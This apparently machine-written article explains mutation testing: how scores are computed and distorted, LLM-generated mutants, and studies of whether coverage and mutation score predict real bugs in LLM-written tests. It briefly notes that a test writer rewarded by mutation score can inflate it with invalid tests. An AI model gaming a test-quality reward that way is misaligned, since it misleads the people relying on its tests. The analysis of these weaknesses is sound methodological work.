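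*Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) distinguishes omissions in the code, the design and the requirements. If the requirements mention century years, B1 is an omission in the code, and a tester who reads the requirements can find it. If the requirements also omit the rule, tests written from them will probably omit it too.

When a suite is meant to grade programs that don't exist yet, its author can measure coverage on the reference solution instead. This helps with B1, because full coverage of the six-line function requires a year such as 1900, which exposes the bug if the test expects the right answer. But the benefit depends on how the reference is written. A reference that just calls the leap-year function in Python's standard library has one line, which any year covers. A candidate can also fail in code with no counterpart in the reference. If a programmer adds a line that returns False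 for every year before 1900, the function gives the wrong answer for 1896 but passes all of S2, which covers every statement and branch of the reference.

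## How is a mutation score computed, and what distorts it?

Mutation testing runs a test suite on many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small fault. The mutation score is the share of mutants on which at least one test fails.

### The procedure

The tool first runs the suite on the original program. Every test has to pass there, because otherwise a failure on a mutant may have nothing to do with the mutation. The tool then applies mutation operators, which are rules for small edits such as swapping `==` for `!=`, changing a constant or replacing a returned value. Each edit produces one mutant. The tool runs the suite on each mutant and counts it as killed if any test fails, or as surviving if they all pass.

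Here are four mutants of the six-line leap-year function.

| Mutant | Line | Original code | Mutated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2 | `if y % 400 == 0` | `if y % 400 != 0` |
| M2 | 5 | `return False` | `return True` |
| M3 | 6 | `return y % 4 == 0` | `return True` |
| M4 | 6 | `return y % 4 == 0` | `return y % 4 <= 0` |

The three tests that gave full statement and branch coverage, 2000 (True), 1900 (False) and 2024 (True), all pass on the correct function. M1 returns False for 2000 and M2 returns True for 1900, so the tests kill both. M3 survives because all three years are divisible by 4.

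M4 also survives, but it is an equivalent mutant, which no valid test could kill. In Python, the remainder after dividing by 4 is always 0, 1, 2 or 3, so "at most 0" means the same as "equal to 0".

The score is therefore 2/4, or 2/3 without the equivalent mutant. Adding a test that 2023 gives False kills M3 and raises the score to 3/3. These four tests make up S2. S2 misses the "divisible by 1,000" mistake but still gets a perfect score, because none of the four mutants contains that mistake.

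### Which mutants to count

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, use two versions of the score:

raw mutation score = mutants killed / all mutants

normalized mutation score = mutants killed / mutants whose changed code the tests reach

The normalized score helps separate weak checking from missing coverage, but a suite can raise it by reaching less code. S1, which tests only 2024 and 2023, kills M1 and M3 and never reaches M2 on line 5. S1 and the three tests above have the same raw score, 2/4, but S1's normalized score is 2/3 and theirs is 2/4. Without M4, S1's normalized score would be 100%, even though it accepts B1 and B2, which the three tests catch.

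The score for a group of programs also depends on how the individual scores are combined. Tip, Bell and Schäfer (2025), in *LLMorpheus*, used a language model to write mutants for 13 JavaScript packages. The average of the 13 scores is about 70%, but pooling all 6,712 mutants gives 53%, because nearly a third of them come from one package whose tests detected only 12% of its mutants. Zhao and colleagues report both averaged and pooled scores, since a few large functions can dominate a pooled score.

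### Equivalent mutants

An equivalent mutant lowers the raw score without revealing any weakness in the tests. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent. At those rates, a suite that killed every non-equivalent mutant would have a raw score between 61% and 96%, so a score of 80% is hard to interpret on its own. Raw scores can still be used to rank two suites tested on the same mutants, because the equivalent ones count against both.

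Equivalence can depend on the programming language and on which inputs are allowed. In Java, dividing −1 by 4 leaves a remainder of −1, so a Java version of M4 would treat the year −1 as a leap year. That version would be equivalent only if the function never had to handle negative years.

No tool can identify every equivalent mutant. To see why, let P be any program that takes no input, and consider this function:

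```
def f(n):
    if finishes_within(P, n):
        return 0
    return 0
```

The helper `finishes_within` runs P for at most *n* steps and reports whether it has finished, so the helper itself always stops. The mutant changes the first `return 0` to `return 1`. If P never finishes, that line never executes and the mutant is equivalent. If P finishes after a million steps, calling the function with *n* = 1,000,000 exposes the difference. A tool that could always recognize equivalent mutants could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure solves it for all programs.

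The proof rules out a perfect detector, but many individual cases are easy. M4 can be decided with one line of reasoning. If the function only has to handle the years 1 to 9999, running both versions on every year shows whether their outputs ever differ.

One established method for detecting equivalent mutants compiles the original and the mutant with optimization turned on and checks whether the machine code is identical. Shu and colleagues compared this method with language models on 1,650 Java mutants. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over equivalent and non-equivalent mutants. A small model they trained for the task scored 86.6%, GPT-4 with a simple prompt 53.6%, and the best compiler-based method 50.8%. Answering "not equivalent" every time would score about 46%.

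These results don't show which method is best. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence of how well prompting current models would work. The researchers counted every pair that failed to compile as an error for the compiler-based method. The small model was trained on other mutants of the same 19 programs, so it might do worse on unfamiliar code.

A detector's mistakes distort the score too. If the detector wrongly labels M3 as equivalent, the score for the tests on 2000, 1900 and 2024 rises from 2/3 to 2/2, and the report no longer shows the gap that the test on 2023 would fill.

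### Duplicate and redundant mutants

Mutants with different code can behave identically. Deleting the century check on lines 4 and 5, or replacing the condition on line 4 with `False`, has the same effect as M2, because every century year is divisible by 4. All three versions behave like B1, and a test on 1900 kills them all. If the tool generates all three, the score for the tests on 2000, 1900 and 2024 (leaving out M4) rises from 2/3 to 4/5, although the tests check nothing new.

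A mutant is redundant if it dies whenever some other mutant does. M1 gives the wrong answer for every year except ordinary leap years such as 2024, so any valid test that kills M2 or M3 also kills M1. Removing M1 and M4 leaves two mutants. The same three tests kill one of them, so the score is now 1/2.

Rule-based tools produce many mutants that almost any test will kill. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, ran one such tool, mutmut, on the 164 short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark. The benchmark's original tests, which average only 7.7 per problem, killed 83% of the 1,778 mutants that ran properly. A much larger test set then exposed faults in 126 of the survivors. Easy mutants raise the scores of both weak and strong suites, which makes them harder to tell apart.

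### False kills

Tools sometimes record a kill when no test has detected the fault, for example after a timeout. A mutation can make a loop endless, so tools stop any mutant that runs for too long. StrykerJS, the JavaScript tool that Tip and colleagues used to run their mutants, counts a timeout as a detection. That is reasonable for an endless loop, but not if the tests were merely slow.

One package in their study, zip-a-folder, shows how much timeouts can affect the score. In the main experiment, its tests failed on 23 of 100 mutants and timed out on 74, for a score of 97%. When the team had the same model generate mutants at a setting that makes its answers more random, the tests failed on 48 of 87 and timed out on only 6, for a score of 62%. The two runs used different mutants, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference in timeouts. Given more time, the tests would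 probably have missed some of the 74.

Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, also cause false kills when they pass on the original and fail by chance on a mutant. Cordy and Papadakis (2019), in *FlakiMe*, made tests fail at random and found that a 5% failure rate changed mutation scores by 2% to 4%. Raising the rate beyond the 5% to 10% range made little further difference. A random failure affects the score only when the mutant would otherwise have survived, which limits the distortion.

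*What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) describes a partial remedy used at Facebook. Engineers added a logging statement to each mutation to confirm that the failing test had executed the changed code. This excludes random failures in tests that never run the mutated code, but a flaky test that does run it can still produce a false kill.

Invalid tests can distort the score more than either. A tool that follows the procedure would reject S3's mistaken test for 2100 before creating any mutants. The table shows what happens if the tool skips that check.

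| Suite | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 (equivalent) | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: 2024, 2023 | killed | not reached | killed | survives | 2/4 |
| 2000, 1900, 2024 | killed | killed | survives | survives | 2/4 |
| S2: 2024, 2023, 1900, 2000 | killed | killed | killed | survives | 3/4 |
| S3 without the check | killed | survives | killed | "killed" | 3/4 |

S3 ties with S2 because S3's invalid test fails on M4, which behaves like the correct function. S3 misses only M2, which behaves like B1. In general, a test that fails on the original program will fail on most of its mutants, so a single invalid test can push the score close to 100% if nobody checks that the tests pass on the original program. Anyone who rewards a test writer for its mutation score needs to run this check first.

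When the original program has a bug, requiring tests to pass on it discards the tests that expose the bug. Because of this problem, called the Regression Only Trap, Zhao and colleagues didn't calculate mutation scores for buggy programs.

### Mutants written by language models

Fixed rules can only make the edits that somebody programmed into them. StrykerJS, for example, has few rules for replacing one function call with another, although programmers often call the wrong function. Adding a rule for every possible replacement would produce far too many mutants, many of them meaningless.

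LLMorpheus uses a language model to generate the edits instead. It replaces one piece of the program with the word PLACEHOLDER and gives the model the surrounding code and the removed piece. It then prompts the model for three buggy replacements and an explanation of how each would change the program's behaviour. LLMorpheus puts placeholders in conditions, loop headers and function calls, but not in plain return values, so it would not generate M2 or M3. If it replaced the condition on line 2 of the leap-year function, the model could generate `y % 1000 == 0`, the mistake that S2 fails to catch.

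In the main experiment, Code Llama, an open model from Meta, suggested 9,967 replacements for the 13 packages. LLMorpheus discarded 29% because they were not valid code, and another 4% because they repeated the original or an earlier suggestion. The tests missed 3,155 of the remaining 6,712 mutants, compared with 1,956 of the 4,969 mutants that StrykerJS produced.

Two of the researchers examined up to 50 of those surviving mutants per package and judged 105 of 517 (20%) to be equivalent, compared with 5 of 430 (about 1%) for StrykerJS. The model often rewrote code without changing what it did, for example by passing a function an extra argument that it ignores.

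On one package, a library for countries and time zones, equivalent mutants account for most of the difference between the two tools' scores. The tests scored 95.7% on StrykerJS's mutants and 86.6% on LLMorpheus's. The researchers examined all 29 LLMorpheus mutants that survived and found that 17 were equivalent. Excluding those 17 raises the LLMorpheus score to 94%.

A language model may also write different mutants each time it is run. At the least random setting, Code Llama produced mostly the same mutants in five runs. At the most random setting tested, five runs on one package produced 4,200 distinct mutants, of which only 17 appeared in every run. To compare two suites fairly, it is therefore best to run both on the same saved set of mutants.

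### Mutants that target gaps in the tests

Kiele and colleagues show the model the existing tests, which LLMorpheus doesn't do, and ask for a subtle bug that those tests all miss but other valid inputs expose. The model also receives the problem statement and a correct solution. It writes one mutant per problem and can't run any code, so it has to infer which cases the tests leave unchecked.

The researchers used HumanEval and 378 problems from MBPP. A mutant counted as a success if it passed the original tests but failed at least one test in EvalPlus, a much larger set of tests for the same problems. The table gives results for mutmut and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of five models.

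| Method | Successes on HumanEval | Successes on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, shown the tests | 144 of 164 (88%) | 299 of 378 (79%) |
| Gemini, not shown the tests | 20 of 164 (12%) | 87 of 378 (23%) |
| mutmut | 126 of 2,841 (4%) | 195 of 3,427 (6%) |

All five models did better when they could see the tests, though the weakest succeeded on only 32% of HumanEval problems. Mutmut looks worse by percentage than by count, because on HumanEval it found nearly as many successful mutants as Gemini but generated 17 times as many mutants in total. The gap in time was smaller, with mutmut taking 54 seconds per successful mutant on HumanEval and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini taking 37.

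Another 65 of Gemini's mutants passed even the EvalPlus tests. One researcher reviewed them and judged 49 to be real bugs that EvalPlus had missed, nine to be equivalent, and seven to depend on cases that the problem statement left unclear. Nobody checked these judgments independently, but they suggest that the success rates are, if anything, too low.

Letting a model run the tests can largely make up for not showing them. Without the tests in the prompt, Gemini's success rate on HumanEval rose from 12% to 84% when it could retry up to twice after seeing why its mutant had failed. With the tests in the prompt, it reached 98% and needed about half as many attempts.

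Mutants that a model writes after seeing the tests are useful for finding missing tests but not for scoring a suite. HumanEval's original tests killed 143 of the 164 mutants that Gemini wrote without seeing the tests, which would be a mutation score of 87%. The same tests killed only 4 of the 157 working mutants that Gemini wrote after seeing them, a score of under 3%. The lower score measures how well Gemini can evade the tests.

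### Meta's ACH system

Meta has used mutants on a large scale to decide which tests to add. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system called ACH, short for Automated Compliance Hardener. It starts from a description of something engineers want to prevent, which in this deployment was a set of past privacy faults. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then does three jobs:

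1. It writes a version of a class (a unit of the program's code) with a similar privacy fault. ACH keeps this mutant only if it compiles and all the existing tests pass on it.
2. It judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original.
3. If it considers the mutant different, it writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant. ACH runs the test on both to make sure.

Between October and December 2024, Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes from apps such as Messenger and WhatsApp. The model generated 31,677 mutants, of which 9,095 compiled and passed the existing tests. A quarter of those were exact copies of the original code. The model classified 4,660 of the rest as not equivalent to the original, and ACH produced 571 tests that killed a mutant.

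To check the equivalence judgments, the team examined 381 mutants by hand. The model's precision was 0.79, but its recall was only 0.47, so it missed about half of the equivalent mutants. Many of its mistakes came from mutants with no new code, only a comment labeling the code as buggy, which could mislead the model when it compared the two versions. These mutants made up about a quarter of the sample. Stripping added comments and discarding exact copies raised precision to 0.95 and recall to 0.96. Foster and colleagues attribute these high figures to the mutants, most of which were either obviously different from the original or obviously the same.

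Equivalent mutants matter less in ACH than they do for a score, because engineers see only tests that have killed a mutant, and a valid test can't kill an equivalent one. When ACH fails to produce a test, the computation is wasted, but nobody has to find out whether the mutant was equivalent or just too difficult for the model. Harman and colleagues point out that this use of mutation testing avoids the equivalent mutant problem.

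Of the 571 tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a tool that kept only tests with new coverage would have discarded them. Engineers on Messenger and WhatsApp reviewed 191 of ACH's tests and accepted 73%. Of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they judged only 36% to be possibly or definitely relevant, but they often accepted the others because they covered new code or checked an unusual case.

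## Do coverage and mutation score predict the detection of real bugs?

Coverage and mutation score can substitute for bug detection only if suites that score higher also catch more real bugs. To check this, researchers score many suites, count the known bugs each one catches, and compute the correlation between the two, usually as Pearson's *r*. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. The studies below mostly call a value under 0.4 weak, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.7 strong.

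### The dispute over human-written tests

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real faults in five open-source programs totalling 321,000 lines of code, using both developer-written and tool-generated test suites. Mutant detection correlated with real fault detection, even when they controlled for coverage.

Inozemtseva and Holmes reported a more discouraging result for coverage in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). They built suites of chosen sizes by sampling from all of a project's tests, then compared each suite's coverage with its ability to kill mutants. The correlation was moderate to high when they ignored the number of tests in a suite, but it typically fell to between low and moderate when they compared only suites of the same size.

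It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a summary for practitioners, concludes that more tests find more bugs, and that the number of tests is the main predictor. That goes a little beyond Inozemtseva and Holmes's experiment, which counted mutants, not real bugs. According to *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?* (2015), a response by a researcher in mutation analysis, Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest replacing coverage with mutation score. But their experiment can't show that mutation score is better, because it used mutation score to measure effectiveness.

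Papadakis and colleagues (2018) evaluated mutation score in the same way, using real bugs. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, the correlation between mutation score and real-bug detection can also largely disappear once suite size is fixed.

The answer also depends on which suites a study compares. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) points out that earlier work usually compared several suites for one program, while a developer normally has one suite and wants to know whether it is good enough. Across suites from many open-source projects, statement coverage predicted mutation kills better than branch, block or path coverage.

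### How suite size creates a correlation

Suppose a project has ten functions, and each test calls one of them at random. The project's only bug is in code that all ten functions share, and each test has a one in twenty chance of triggering it, regardless of which function the test calls. A test's coverage is then unrelated to whether it finds the bug.

If each test independently has a 10% chance of reaching any given function and a 5% chance of finding the bug, a suite of 5 tests reaches 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the functions on average and finds the bug with probability 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%. A suite of 50 tests reaches 99.5% of the functions on average and finds the bug with probability 92%. Plotting suites of both sizes together therefore shows a correlation between coverage and detection. The correlation disappears among suites of exactly 5 tests, because it came from the difference in suite size.

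However, fixing the size can leave little variation in coverage, which lowers the correlation even where the relationship is real. In this example, nearly every 50-test suite reaches all ten functions. A low correlation at a fixed size is therefore weaker evidence against coverage than it looks, particularly for large suites.

### The 2026 replication with language models

Zhao and colleagues repeated both lines of work on tests written by language models. They used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. For each bug, it includes the buggy and fixed versions of the code and developer tests that expose the bug. The researchers kept 318 methods, from 17 projects, that developers had changed to fix a bug. Each method had to exist in both versions, and at least one developer test had to fail on the buggy version.

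The team used 11 models from six companies. It ran two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one suite for the fixed version of every method and another for the buggy version. This produced 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests, or about 12 per suite. The team asked for unit tests and gave the model the method and some of the surrounding code, such as constructors and fields.

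By the study's definition, a suite detects a bug if at least one of its tests passes on the fixed version and fails on the buggy one. Invalid tests in the same suite don't count against it. A suite with one test that reveals the bug and nine that fail on the correct code would count as a success, although it would be useless for grading because it rejects the correct program.

To get points for a correlation, the researchers repeatedly drew 100 methods at random, each with one suite. For each draw they recorded the average coverage, the average mutation score and the share of the 100 bugs that the suites detected. They then looked at the data in three ways:

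- The combined view puts draws from all the models together.
- The within-model view uses only draws from a single model.
- The across-model view drops the random draws and reduces each setting to one point, so it has 13 points.

The table gives the correlations with bug detection for suites that the models wrote from the fixed code. For the last two columns, the team cut each suite to 3 or 10 randomly chosen tests. An asterisk marks values that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

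| Measure | Combined | Within one model | Across models | Across models, 3 tests | Across models, 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.368 | mostly under 0.2 | 0.617 | 0.205* | 0.589 |
| Branch coverage | 0.385 | mostly under 0.2 | 0.861 | 0.679 | 0.858 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.379 | mostly under 0.2 | 0.573 | 0.098* | 0.587 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.475 | weak | 0.863 | 0.702 | 0.833 |
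| Normalized mutation score | 0.511 | weak | 0.493* | 0.354* | 0.532* |

When one model's tests cover more branches or kill more mutants than another's, they usually catch more bugs too. The study also reports Kendall's τ, which depends only on rankings, as 0.761 for both measures. This means that in about seven of every eight pairs of the 13 settings, the setting with higher branch coverage also detects more bugs.

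Within one model, that relationship almost disappears. Averages over random sets of methods correlate about as strongly as the values for individual methods do, so the weak correlation means that how well a model covers a method is only weakly related to whether it catches that method's bugs.

Both results can be true if overall ability drives the differences between models. A stronger model probably covers more of the code and also writes better assertions, so coverage and bug detection rise together. Within one model, ability is constant, so only the differences between methods remain.

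Suite size mattered little. Across the 13 settings, the number of tests had a correlation of about 0.4 with bug detection, which was not significant, and holding size fixed left the strongest correlations largely intact. The earlier studies could still be right about size. Zhao and colleagues explain that a larger suite in those studies was a larger sample from one project's tests, whereas a language model tends to write more tests for a method that needs more. The disagreement is also narrower than it appears from the headline figures, because the older studies compared suites sampled from the same body of tests. The within-model view is the closest match to that comparison, and the new correlations there are weak too.

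The results support raw mutation score over the normalized version. This is plausible because a suite that raises its normalized score by reaching less code will miss the bugs in the code it doesn't reach.

### How firm are the correlations across models?

With only 13 points, the 95% confidence interval around *r* = 0.861 is wide, from roughly 0.59 to 0.96 by a standard calculation. Even this interval assumes that the 13 settings are independent, but two models appear twice and several share a developer.

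The correlations also depend on how the team combined the methods. The table uses averaged scores. With pooled scores, the correlation fell to 0.542 for branch coverage, narrowly missing significance, and to 0.622 for raw mutation score. The two headline correlations are thus the highest of several that the team computed, though they are unlikely to be due to chance, since both *p*-values are below 0.0002.

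All the bugs come from Java programs, and every model received the same kind of prompt. Defects4J is also old enough that the models may have seen its developer tests in training. The researchers can't rule this out, but they note that the models wrote quite different tests for the buggy and fixed versions of the same method, which suggests that the models were responding to the code in the prompt.

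The 13 settings include models of quite different ability, which tends to raise the correlation. The study is therefore much less useful for choosing between two leading models with nearly equal branch coverage than one might expect from an *r* of 0.86.

### What this means for rewards

Training a model to write tests by reinforcement learning typically involves sampling several of its suites for one task and reinforcing those with higher rewards. Using coverage or mutation score as the reward helps only if the higher-scoring suites in that group are better at catching bugs. In the study, the measures did well when comparing different models but predicted least within a single model, which is the comparison closest to this kind of training.

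But the within-model view does not compare several suites for the same method either, because each setting produced only one suite for each version of a method. The draws therefore differ in which methods they contain, and differences between methods can hide a relationship that holds within each method, as in this invented example.

| Method | Suite | Branch coverage | Chance of catching the bug |
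|---|---|---|---|
| Short method, subtle bug | A | 90% | 10% |
| Short method, subtle bug | B | 100% | 20% |
| Long method, obvious bug | C | 50% | 50% |
| Long method, obvious bug | D | 60% | 60% |

For each method, the suite with more coverage is better at catching the bug, so coverage would be a sensible reward. Across the two methods, higher coverage goes with worse detection, because the short method is easy to cover and its bug is hard to catch. In other cases, coverage can predict detection across methods but not show which of two suites for the same method is better.

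The study therefore gives a reason to doubt coverage and mutation score as rewards, but it isn't conclusive. A direct test would have one model write many suites for each buggy method and check whether the higher-scoring suites catch the bug more often.

### How closely do mutants resemble real bugs?

Mutation score can only be as informative as the mutants used to compute it. Zhao and colleagues used PIT, a Java tool that generates mutants by fixed rules. If mutants behaved more like real bugs, mutation score might better predict whether a test suite catches real bugs.

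Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, compared mutants written by language models with those from PIT and other tools. They started from the fixed versions of 851 buggy Java programs, generated mutants of the code that had contained each bug, and ran the existing tests on them. They then compared the tests that failed on each mutant with the tests that fail on the real bug. Three of their measures build on this comparison:

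- A mutant is coupled to the bug if at least one test that reveals the bug also kills the mutant. The coupling rate is the share of mutants that are coupled.
- The real-bug detection rate is the share of bugs for which at least one mutant fails a test that reveals the bug. Despite its name, it rates a way of making mutants and not a test suite.
- The Ochiai coefficient measures how far the two sets of failing tests agree. If *F*ₘ is the set of tests that fail on the mutant and *F*_b the set that fail on the bug, then

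Ochiai = |*F*ₘ ∩ *F*_b| / √(|*F*ₘ| × |*F*_b|).

The coefficient is 1 if exactly the same tests fail and 0 if no test fails on both.

Suppose the real bug is B1, the leap-year function without the century rule, and the suite checks for the right answers for 2023, 2024, 1900, 2000 and 2100. B1 fails on 1900 and 2100. M1, M2 and M3 are the mutants of the correct function from the discussion of mutation scores.

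| Mutant | Change | Tests that fail | Ochiai with B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | `==` becomes `!=` on line 2 | 2023, 1900, 2000, 2100 | 2/√(4 × 2) ≈ 0.71 |
| M2 | line 5 returns True | 1900, 2100 | 2/√(2 × 2) = 1 |
| M3 | line 6 always returns True | 2023 | 0 |

M1 and M2 are coupled to B1, so the coupling rate is 2/3. The average Ochiai coefficient is about 0.57, and B1 counts as detected.

M1 also shows that coupling is a lenient standard. Every test that reveals B1 kills M1, but a test on 2023 kills M1 without revealing B1. For a mutation score to predict bug detection, a test that kills the mutant should be likely to reveal the bug, which coupling does not require. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) propose a measure called probabilistic coupling, which approximates the chance that a suite meeting a given set of test goals will detect a particular fault.

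The next table shows some results from Wang, Chen and colleagues. PIT and Major use fixed rules to generate mutants. The team adapted LLMorpheus, which uses a language model, from JavaScript to Java. In LLMut, their own prompt, they give the model six real bugs as examples and ask for one mutant per line of code.

| Source of mutants | Real-bug detection rate | Coupling rate | Average Ochiai | Mutants that compile |
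|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 40.1% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 100% |
| Major | 66.9% | 38.9% | 35.5% | 97% |
| LLMorpheus with DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 52.0% | 26.0% | 68.1% |
| LLMut with GPT-4o | 89.9% | 50.6% | 56.2% | 76.4% |
| LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 | 91.1% | 50.8% | 59.8% | 77.6% |
| LLMut with StarChat-β | 38.5% | 34.0% | 21.7% | 16.4% |

The stronger language models matched more bugs than the rule-based tools. PIT generated about 341,000 mutants, ten times as many as the 34,000 from LLMut with DeepSeek-V3, but matched fewer than half as many bugs. But StarChat-β, a small language model from 2023, did no better than PIT on bug detection, and most of its output didn't compile.

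Memorization could explain part of the lead, since most of the bugs were public long before the models were trained. The researchers therefore added 246 bugs from programming contests held between March and June 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ends. On these, LLMut with GPT-4o matched 208 bugs (85%), compared with 138 (56%) for Major and 121 (49%) for PIT, so most of the lead remains.

The methods differ much less by a stricter standard, which counts a mutant as a substitute for a bug only if both fail exactly the same tests. This was true of 10.1% of PIT's mutants, 9.6% of Major's, 11.2% of LLMut's with DeepSeek-V3 and 11.8% of LLMorpheus's with the same model. Much of the advantage in coupling comes from mutants that, like M1, fail some of the same tests as the bug and some others as well.

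An uncoupled mutant has an Ochiai coefficient of 0 and no mutant has one above 1, so the average over all mutants can't exceed the coupling rate. LLMut's average of 59.8% is higher than its coupling rate of 50.8% only because the team first averages the mutants of each bug and then gives every bug equal weight, whether it has two mutants or fifty.

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, gives very different figures for the same prompt. LLMut with GPT-4o has an average Ochiai coefficient of only 10.4% on 701 Defects4J bugs and 3.8% on 1,290 contest bugs. The two papers use different bugs, but missing mutants probably explain more of the difference. In the later experiment, GPT-4o produced only 14% of the requested mutants for Defects4J and 6% for the contest bugs. The mutants it did produce had coupling rates of 38%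 and 63% respectively. The averages would be low if bugs without mutants counted as 0.

Wang, Deng and colleagues propose a system, SMART, to improve on this. It splits a method into smaller pieces and shows similar bugs, drawn from 130,000 real fixes, to a model trained on 13,760 mutants coupled to real bugs. Using a version of Qwen 2.5 with only 7 billion parameters, SMART had an average coefficient of 29.3% on Defects4J and 50.1% on the contest bugs. With the LLMut prompt, the same model averaged 14.6% and 11.2%.

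Neither paper checks whether scores based on these mutants predict bug detection any better. Both use existing tests to compare mutants with bugs. The natural next experiment would be to repeat Zhao and colleagues' correlations with model-written mutants instead of PIT's. PIT's coupling rate of 23.5% was the lowest of the 15 that Wang, Chen and colleagues measured, so better mutants could change the correlations.

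### When the model sees buggy code

All the correlations so far come from suites that the models wrote when given the fixed code. This setup matches regression testing, but tests are often meant to find bugs in the code the model is given.

Zhao and colleagues also measured coverage on the buggy versions for the suites that the models had written from those versions. They describe the correlation between coverage and bug detection as weak in all three views, including the comparison across models. Mutation analysis does not apply here because of the Regression Only Trap.

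An example from the study shows why coverage stops helping. The Java method `StringUtils.equals` should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents, even if they are stored in different types of object, such as `String` and `StringBuilder`. The buggy version uses `String`'s own `equals` method, which returns false whenever the other object is not also a `String`.

Given the fixed version of the code, a model wrote a test asserting that "abc" as a `String` equals "abc" as a `StringBuilder`. Given the buggy version and the same prompt, it wrote a test asserting that the same two inputs are not equal. Both tests run the same code, so coverage can't distinguish them. The second test triggers the bug but asserts the wrong answer.

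### Tests that enforce a fault

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measures how often this happens. In the paper's terms, a test is fault-enforcing if it passes on the faulty code and fails on the correct code, as the mistaken leap-year test for 2100 does.

The researchers took 145 pull requests (proposed code changes) that three large Python projects had accepted, and treated the resulting code as correct. They created 60,780 mutants of this code to serve as faults. They kept only the mutants that the project's own tests missed and that a language model could expose with a test when shown the original and mutated code.

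Next, the researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the change, the faulty code from after it, and the differences between them, but never the correct version. The model had up to six turns to write a test that passed on the faulty code and covered the changed lines. Existing generators discard tests that still fail at the end, but the researchers kept them to see which bugs those tests would have caught.

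| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault (fails on faulty code, passes on correct code) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Enforces the fault (passes on faulty code, fails on correct code) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforced a fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed one. A generator that keeps only passing tests would discard every test that reveals a fault, and between 11% and 29% of the tests it kept would enforce one, depending on the project.

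In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings raised an error. The generated test asserted that the call should raise that error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, but when the researchers excluded those cases, the remaining fault-enforcing tests still outnumbered the revealing tests.

Another reason to be cautious about coverage is that most of the tests for SciPy and Qiskit passed on both the faulty and the correct code, even though every test had to cover lines that the pull request had changed. Some of these tests may never have executed the fault, which could be elsewhere in the same function or in another method of the same class.

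Fault-enforcing tests also tend to last. Charoosaei and colleagues carried each fault and its test forward through the project's later pull requests, and 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault at the end. In nearly all the other cases, somebody had rewritten the code that contained the fault. The projects' own tests eventually failed on 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

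These percentages apply to small artificial faults and to one fairly small model. They also vary widely between pull requests, with a 95% interval of 8.4% to 26.2% for SciPy's fault-enforcing share. A stronger model might notice more of the faults, or it might more faithfully follow the instruction to write passing tests and so enforce more of the faults. The researchers recommend that tools report a failing test as a possible bug in the code instead of repairing or discarding it, as current generators do.

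## Which buggy programs should a suite be scored against?

A fault-detection rate depends on the pool of buggy programs as much as on the suite, and which of two suites scores higher can depend on whether we count programs or distinct bugs. Suppose 80 of 100 wrong programs share one easy bug, and each of the other 20 has its own subtle bug. A suite that catches only the easy bug rejects 80% of the programs but catches just 1 of the 21 distinct bugs, or about 5%. A suite that catches every subtle bug but misses the easy one rejects 20% of the programs and catches about 95% of the bugs.

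Counting the buggy programs a suite catches makes sense if the pool resembles the programs the suite will grade. If 80% of a model's wrong answers contain the same easy mistake, a suite that catches only that mistake will accept just one in five wrong answers. Counting distinct bugs measures thoroughness better because copies of a common mistake don't dominate the score. But it gives a very rare bug the same weight as the most common one, and it requires a way to decide which programs have the same bug.

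### Grouping programs by the tests they fail

Contest datasets contain too many wrong programs for anyone to read. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) groups them automatically by recording which of a problem's official tests each program fails. The table does this for four wrong leap-year functions, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

| Program | 1900 | 2000 | 2100 | 2400 |
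|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1: no century rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B2: no century year is ever a leap year | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B3: "divisible by 1,000" instead of 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M1: `!=` instead of `==` on line 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

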